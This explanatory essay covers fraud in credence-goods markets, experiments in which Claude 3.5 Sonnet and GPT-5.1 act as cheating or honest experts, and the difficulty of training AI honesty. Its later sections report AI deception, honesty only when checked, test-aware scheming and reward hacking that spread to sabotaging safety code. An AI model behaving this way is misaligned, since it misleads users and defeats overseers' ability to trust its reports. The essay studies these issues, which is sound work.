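Theory predicts that every seller in an unprotected market will undertreat and overcharge. Even a spiteful seller can't do more harm than that, so unusual motives can only improve the result. With verifiability and equal markups, theory predicts that every buyer gets the right service. Kind sellers can't improve on this, but sellers with other unusual motives can make it worse, because they earn the same profit when they choose the wrong service.

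At prices of 4 for the cheap service and 8 for the expensive one, the seller earns 2 on either. A buyer with a minor problem gains 6 from the cheap service and 2 from the expensive one. A buyer with a serious problem loses 4 on the cheap service and gains 2 from the expensive one. A seller who wants both sides to earn the same will therefore sell everybody the expensive service, which always leaves each side with 2. The seller earns no more this way than by selling the cheap service, even though it looks like greed.

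To find out how common such motives are, Kerschbamer and colleagues ran new markets with 64 sellers and 64 buyers. The software fixed the price of the expensive service at 8 and varied the price of the cheap one, so each seller faced some choices where providing the right service cost them money and some where it didn't. The researchers could classify 53 of the 64 sellers.

| What the seller seems to want | Choice for a minor problem at 4 and 8 | Choice for a serious problem | Sellers |
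|---|---|---|---|
| the largest total for both sides | cheap | expensive | 26 |
| equal earnings | expensive | expensive | 13 |
| low earnings for the buyer | expensive | cheap | 3 |
| unequal earnings | cheap | cheap | 2 |
| only their own profit | either | either | 9 |

Only 13 of the 53 sellers behaved as the standard theory assumes, following their profit and choosing the right service when both services paid the same. Another 13 provided the right service even when it cost them money, and 10 gave up money to make earnings more equal.

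Most of the rest undertreated buyers for a small gain. When the price of the cheap service rose from 4 to 5, the share of serious problems that sellers undertreated rose from 10% to 74% in one version of the experiment and from 24% to 78% in the other. A seller who undertreated a serious problem gained 1, and the buyer lost 7.

Kerschbamer and colleagues conclude that customers should choose experts for their attitudes as well as their training. They suggest that a record of volunteer work could help screen applicants for health care jobs, because volunteering comes more easily to people who care about others. Such screening works less well once applicants know that volunteering counts. Promises may also help, since Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which sellers who had made a non-binding promise to the buyer cheated less, as one would expect if they felt guilty about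 disappointing people.

### How a few honest experts can help the others cheat

Having more honest experts doesn't always reduce fraud. Liu (2006), in *Credence Goods Markets with Conscientious and Selfish Experts*, models a market with one expert, who may be selfish or conscientious. A conscientious expert cares enough about solving problems to repair a serious one for free. Either type may refuse a job but must solve any problem they accept, and the buyer can't see which repair they performed.

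Suppose half of all problems are serious. Solving a serious problem costs the expert 9 and is worth 12 to the buyer, and solving a minor one costs 2 and is worth 4. If the expert is certainly selfish, the most profitable prices are 4 and 12, and buyers refuse the price of 12 four times out of five, leaving 80% of serious problems unsolved. These refusals keep the expert honest, because calling a minor problem serious earns $0.2 \times (12 - 2) = 2$ on average, the same as the honest $4 - 2 = 2$.

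Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the expert is conscientious. A conscientious expert can charge a single price and repair everything. A selfish one can post the same price, repair the minor problems and turn the serious ones away. A buyer who receives an offer can't tell which type made it, and estimates the chance of a serious problem at $0.05/0.55 \approx 9\%$. The buyer will therefore pay up to

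$$0.09 \times 12 + 0.91 \times 4 \approx 4.7$$

At this price the selfish expert earns an average of about 1.36 per buyer, compared with 1.30 under the honest price list. Now 90% of serious problems remain unsolved, so the chance of meeting a conscientious expert has made the market worse. In this example, that chance improves the market only if it is above 20%.

Liu says the selfish expert overcharges, because the price exceeds 4, the value of a minor repair. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer call this definition of overcharging somewhat unusual, but the unsolved problems are a loss under any definition. The journal version, *Credence Goods Markets With Conscientious And Selfish Experts* (2011), reports that conscientious experts can increase fraud in a competitive market too.

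*On the role of verifiability and commitment in credence goods markets* (Fong, Liu and Wright, 2014) studies a market where buyers can verify the service and refuse it, but can't hold the expert liable. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain how honest experts make cheating more profitable in this market. Suppose the values are again 12 and 4, and every selfish expert recommends the expensive service to everyone. If all experts are selfish, following this recommendation is worth 8 to the average buyer. Honest experts don't recommend the expensive service for minor problems, so if a fifth of experts are honest, following the recommendation is worth about 8.4, and selfish experts can charge more for the same bad advice.

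Raters may be misled in a similar way. If most answers that cite a statute cite the right one, raters have good reason to trust citations, and the occasional wrong answer with a confident citation will win more comparisons. This is conjecture, but it could happen without a selfish expert, as long as raters judge an answer by its resemblance to answers that are usually right.

### Markets of people, of models and of both

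Erlei compared human experts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, in one-round markets that used the same costs and values as the 2011 experiment.

The model first played both buyers and experts, in 40 simulated markets for each combination of rules and goals. With no protection or with verifiability, no buyer visited an expert. Prices were mostly too high, and buyers stayed away even when equal markups gave the expert no reason to cheat. With liability, every buyer visited one.

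Experts whose prompt told them to maximize their own payoff, or stated no goal, cheated whenever the rules allowed it. Two other goals made them more honest, with exceptions. An "efficiency-loving" expert, told to maximize the total payoff of both players, never mistreated buyers under verifiability. Under liability, it overcharged 92% of the time, because overcharging doesn't change the total. The four buyers then earned 8.64 together, less than the 12 they earned with openly selfish experts. An "inequity-averse" expert, told to care only about fairness, charged the honest price 98% of the time under liability but undertreated half of the serious problems under verifiability.

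Erlei then recruited about 300 people for each role. Roughly 30% of the human experts planned to cheat at least one buyer, far fewer than theory predicts. In a third market, human buyers faced the model, instructed to maximize the earnings of a human it represented. Without protection, 44–50% of buyers visited the model, compared with 66% when the experts were human.

| Experts and buyers | No protection | Verifiability | Liability |
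|---|---|---|---|
| people and people | 61% | 65% | 84% |
| self-interested model and people | 37% | 39% | 84% |
| model and model | 27% | 27% | 100% |

The percentages show how much of the highest possible income each market produced. A market without any trade still reaches 27%, because buyers earn something by staying out.

In one variation, Erlei added 300 buyers' choices from the human market to the model's prompt. Under verifiability, the model then charged 4 and 8, copying the prices of people who were mostly honest. These equal markups should signal honesty, and the model attracted 67% of buyers, as many as the human experts did, but it gave all of them the cheap service. A buyer who trusted the prices could expect to gain 4 on average but gained only 1, less than the 1.6 for staying out.

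In the last experiment, human experts could let the model set prices and choose treatments for them. A large majority did, and even more did so when they could choose its goal. A small majority of those chose a goal that took the buyer's earnings into account. Some of the 610 buyers could see the model's goal and others couldn't. Without protection, the results were as follows:

| The model's goal | Buyers who visited an expert | Efficiency | Average earnings per buyer | Average earnings per expert |
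|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert's choice, disclosed | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| expert's choice, hidden | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| always selfish, disclosed | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| always selfish, hidden | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

Disclosure helped mainly by changing buyers' choice of expert. When experts could choose the model's goal but buyers couldn't see it, 53% of buyers chose a selfish model, probably because it charged the least. When buyers could see the goal, 11% chose a selfish model, and the share choosing an efficiency-loving one rose from 20% to 58%. Disclosure also raised efficiency under verifiability, but made no significant difference under liability.

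Without protection, experts earned the most from a selfish model with a hidden goal, so they can't always be relied on to disclose it. But under verifiability, they earned the most when they could choose the goal and buyers could see it. In the experiment, buyers could trust the disclosure because Erlei made it. A real seller could claim any goal, and Erlei expects buyers to treat such claims as cheap talk unless regulation backs them. The experts also chose their goals without knowing that buyers might see them, and some might have chosen differently had they known.

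### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub repeated the model-only markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They ran 50 one-round markets and 15 sixteen-round markets for each combination of rules and goals.

Buyers in the one-round markets responded to how high prices were and ignored the incentives those prices gave the expert. Under verifiability, the self-interested expert charged 5 and 9, with equal markups, and no buyer came. The expert without a stated goal charged 4 and 7, which makes the cheap service more profitable, and every buyer came. Without protection, buyers visited only the efficiency-loving expert, whose prices of 2 and 6 just covered its costs. Under liability, all buyers traded regardless of the expert's goal.

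In the longer markets, competition lowered prices within a few rounds, and most buyers then took part. Experts continued to commit fraud unless their goals included the buyer's interests. The table shows the share of serious problems that experts undertreated and compares it with the results for people in the 2011 experiment. In half of the markets, buyers could recognize an expert they had dealt with before.

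| Expert's goal | No protection, anonymous | No protection, recognizable | Verifiability, anonymous | Verifiability, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none stated | 99.8% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| fairness (inequity-averse) | 2% | 5% | 0.2% | 2% |
| total payoff (efficiency-loving) | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| people, 2011 | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |

The inequity-averse experts were less honest than they look from these numbers, because they overtreated 25–39% of minor problems. Like the human sellers who wanted equal earnings, they seem to have used the expensive service to keep the buyer from earning more than they did. The efficiency-loving experts overtreated less than 10% of minor problems in three of the four markets and 32% in the other. They also charged so little that, without protection, the four of them together lost about 60 over the 16 rounds,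 which a real business couldn't keep up.

Making experts recognizable slightly reduced fraud in some markets and increased it in others, and it could raise or lower income. Erlei and Meub measure efficiency on a scale where 0% means no trade. In the unprotected market, making experts recognizable raised efficiency from 47% to 78% when they had no stated goal, but lowered it from 50% to 19% when they were self-interested. With self-interested, recognizable experts, the four buyers in that market earned a total of 55 over 16 rounds, although they could have earned 102 by staying out. They could see which expert had cheated them, yet kept buying as long as prices were low.

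Verifiability didn't reliably help either. When no goal was stated and experts were anonymous, it reduced efficiency from 47% to 9%. Erlei and Meub also compare these figures with those for people, but the efficiency percentages aren't directly comparable because human sellers in 2011 received 1.6 for every idle round and the models received nothing.

As buyers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided experts it had reason to distrust, while GPT-5.1 chose experts with low prices. Neither is a current model, and a newer one might behave differently. As experts, both models cheated by default but, with exceptions, became far more honest when the prompt included a one-sentence instruction to care about the other player.

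### What a sentence in a prompt leaves open

These results show that a model can act on an instruction such as "You only care about fairness between yourself and Player B". They don't show what happens if a developer tries to train fairness into a model and then leaves the instruction out, or if a later instruction conflicts with the training.

The set-up also partly explains the default behavior. Even the experts without a stated goal had to "find a strategy to play this game". In the one-round markets, their prompt included a reminder that there would be no future visits and, where there was no liability, a statement that they had no legal obligation to solve anyone's problem. A model that cheats Player B under these conditions might still answer a tenant honestly.

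Human participants played for small sums, and no money was at stake in the model-only markets. The experts also always knew exactly what the buyer needed, whereas an honest model can still misread the statute and give the tenant advice that loses them the deposit.

### Who checks that the model is honest?

Unlike a car owner, a developer can try to give its expert honest motives. Suppose a developer uses raters' judgments to train a model to tell users what it has good reason to believe and to admit what it doesn't know. On the tenant's question, an answer that only sounds honest will still earn at least as much reward as an honest one.

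The argument is circular. The developer wanted an honest model because raters can't check its answers, but the developer can't confirm that training made the model honest without raters who can check them.

A model that is always honest and a model that is honest only when somebody can check give the same answers to checkable questions, so no reward or test that uses only those questions can separate them. On other questions, raters favor the second model whenever a bluff is more convincing than the truth. The second model needn't plan this, because training could have given it different habits for different kinds of questions, such as reporting failed tests accurately but sounding certain about the law.

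### Teaching honesty on checkable tasks

One reply is that a developer could reward honesty only where it can check the model's claims, and rely on that honesty carrying over to claims it can't check. A model that has learned to report a missing file or admit that its program fails might also admit that it isn't sure about the deposit. There is some evidence that this can work.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying or secretly withholding information. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% on 26 tests that differed from the training tasks. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they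 might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes nobody is checking.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tried a separate reward for honesty. After answering, GPT-5 Thinking wrote a report on where it had broken its instructions or cut corners. The reward for this report depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer. In situations unlike those in training, the model often confessed to faults it had concealed in its answer, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. The report can cover only faults the model recognizes, so a model that sincerely believes the wrong statute applies won't report that error.

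The strongest evidence against relying on this comes from Anthropic. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks taken from the company's real training. The model then misbehaved well beyond those tasks, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. The researchers next gave it ordinary preference training on chat-like prompts. Afterward it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

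Whether training carries over to new questions may also depend on what the reward teaches. In Yue and Vance's 2026 experiments, the form of an answer spread to new questions more easily than wrong facts did. Saying "I don't know" may spread easily too, since it is a form. But knowing when to say it takes knowledge of the subject, and training with their strict judge produced a model that declined to name capitals it could have named correctly.

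In all these experiments, the researchers could check whether the model had been honest. A developer could do the same for the tenant's question by paying housing lawyers. It could reward honesty on programming tasks, leave legal questions to lay raters, and then have the lawyers check a random sample of the model's legal answers. Comparing that model with one trained only on the lay ratings would show whether honesty had carried over to law. The lawyers would also have to establish what the model knew, because a wrong answer may be an honest mistake. The developer would still have to assume that the model behaves the same way on questions no expert can settle as on the ones the lawyers checked.
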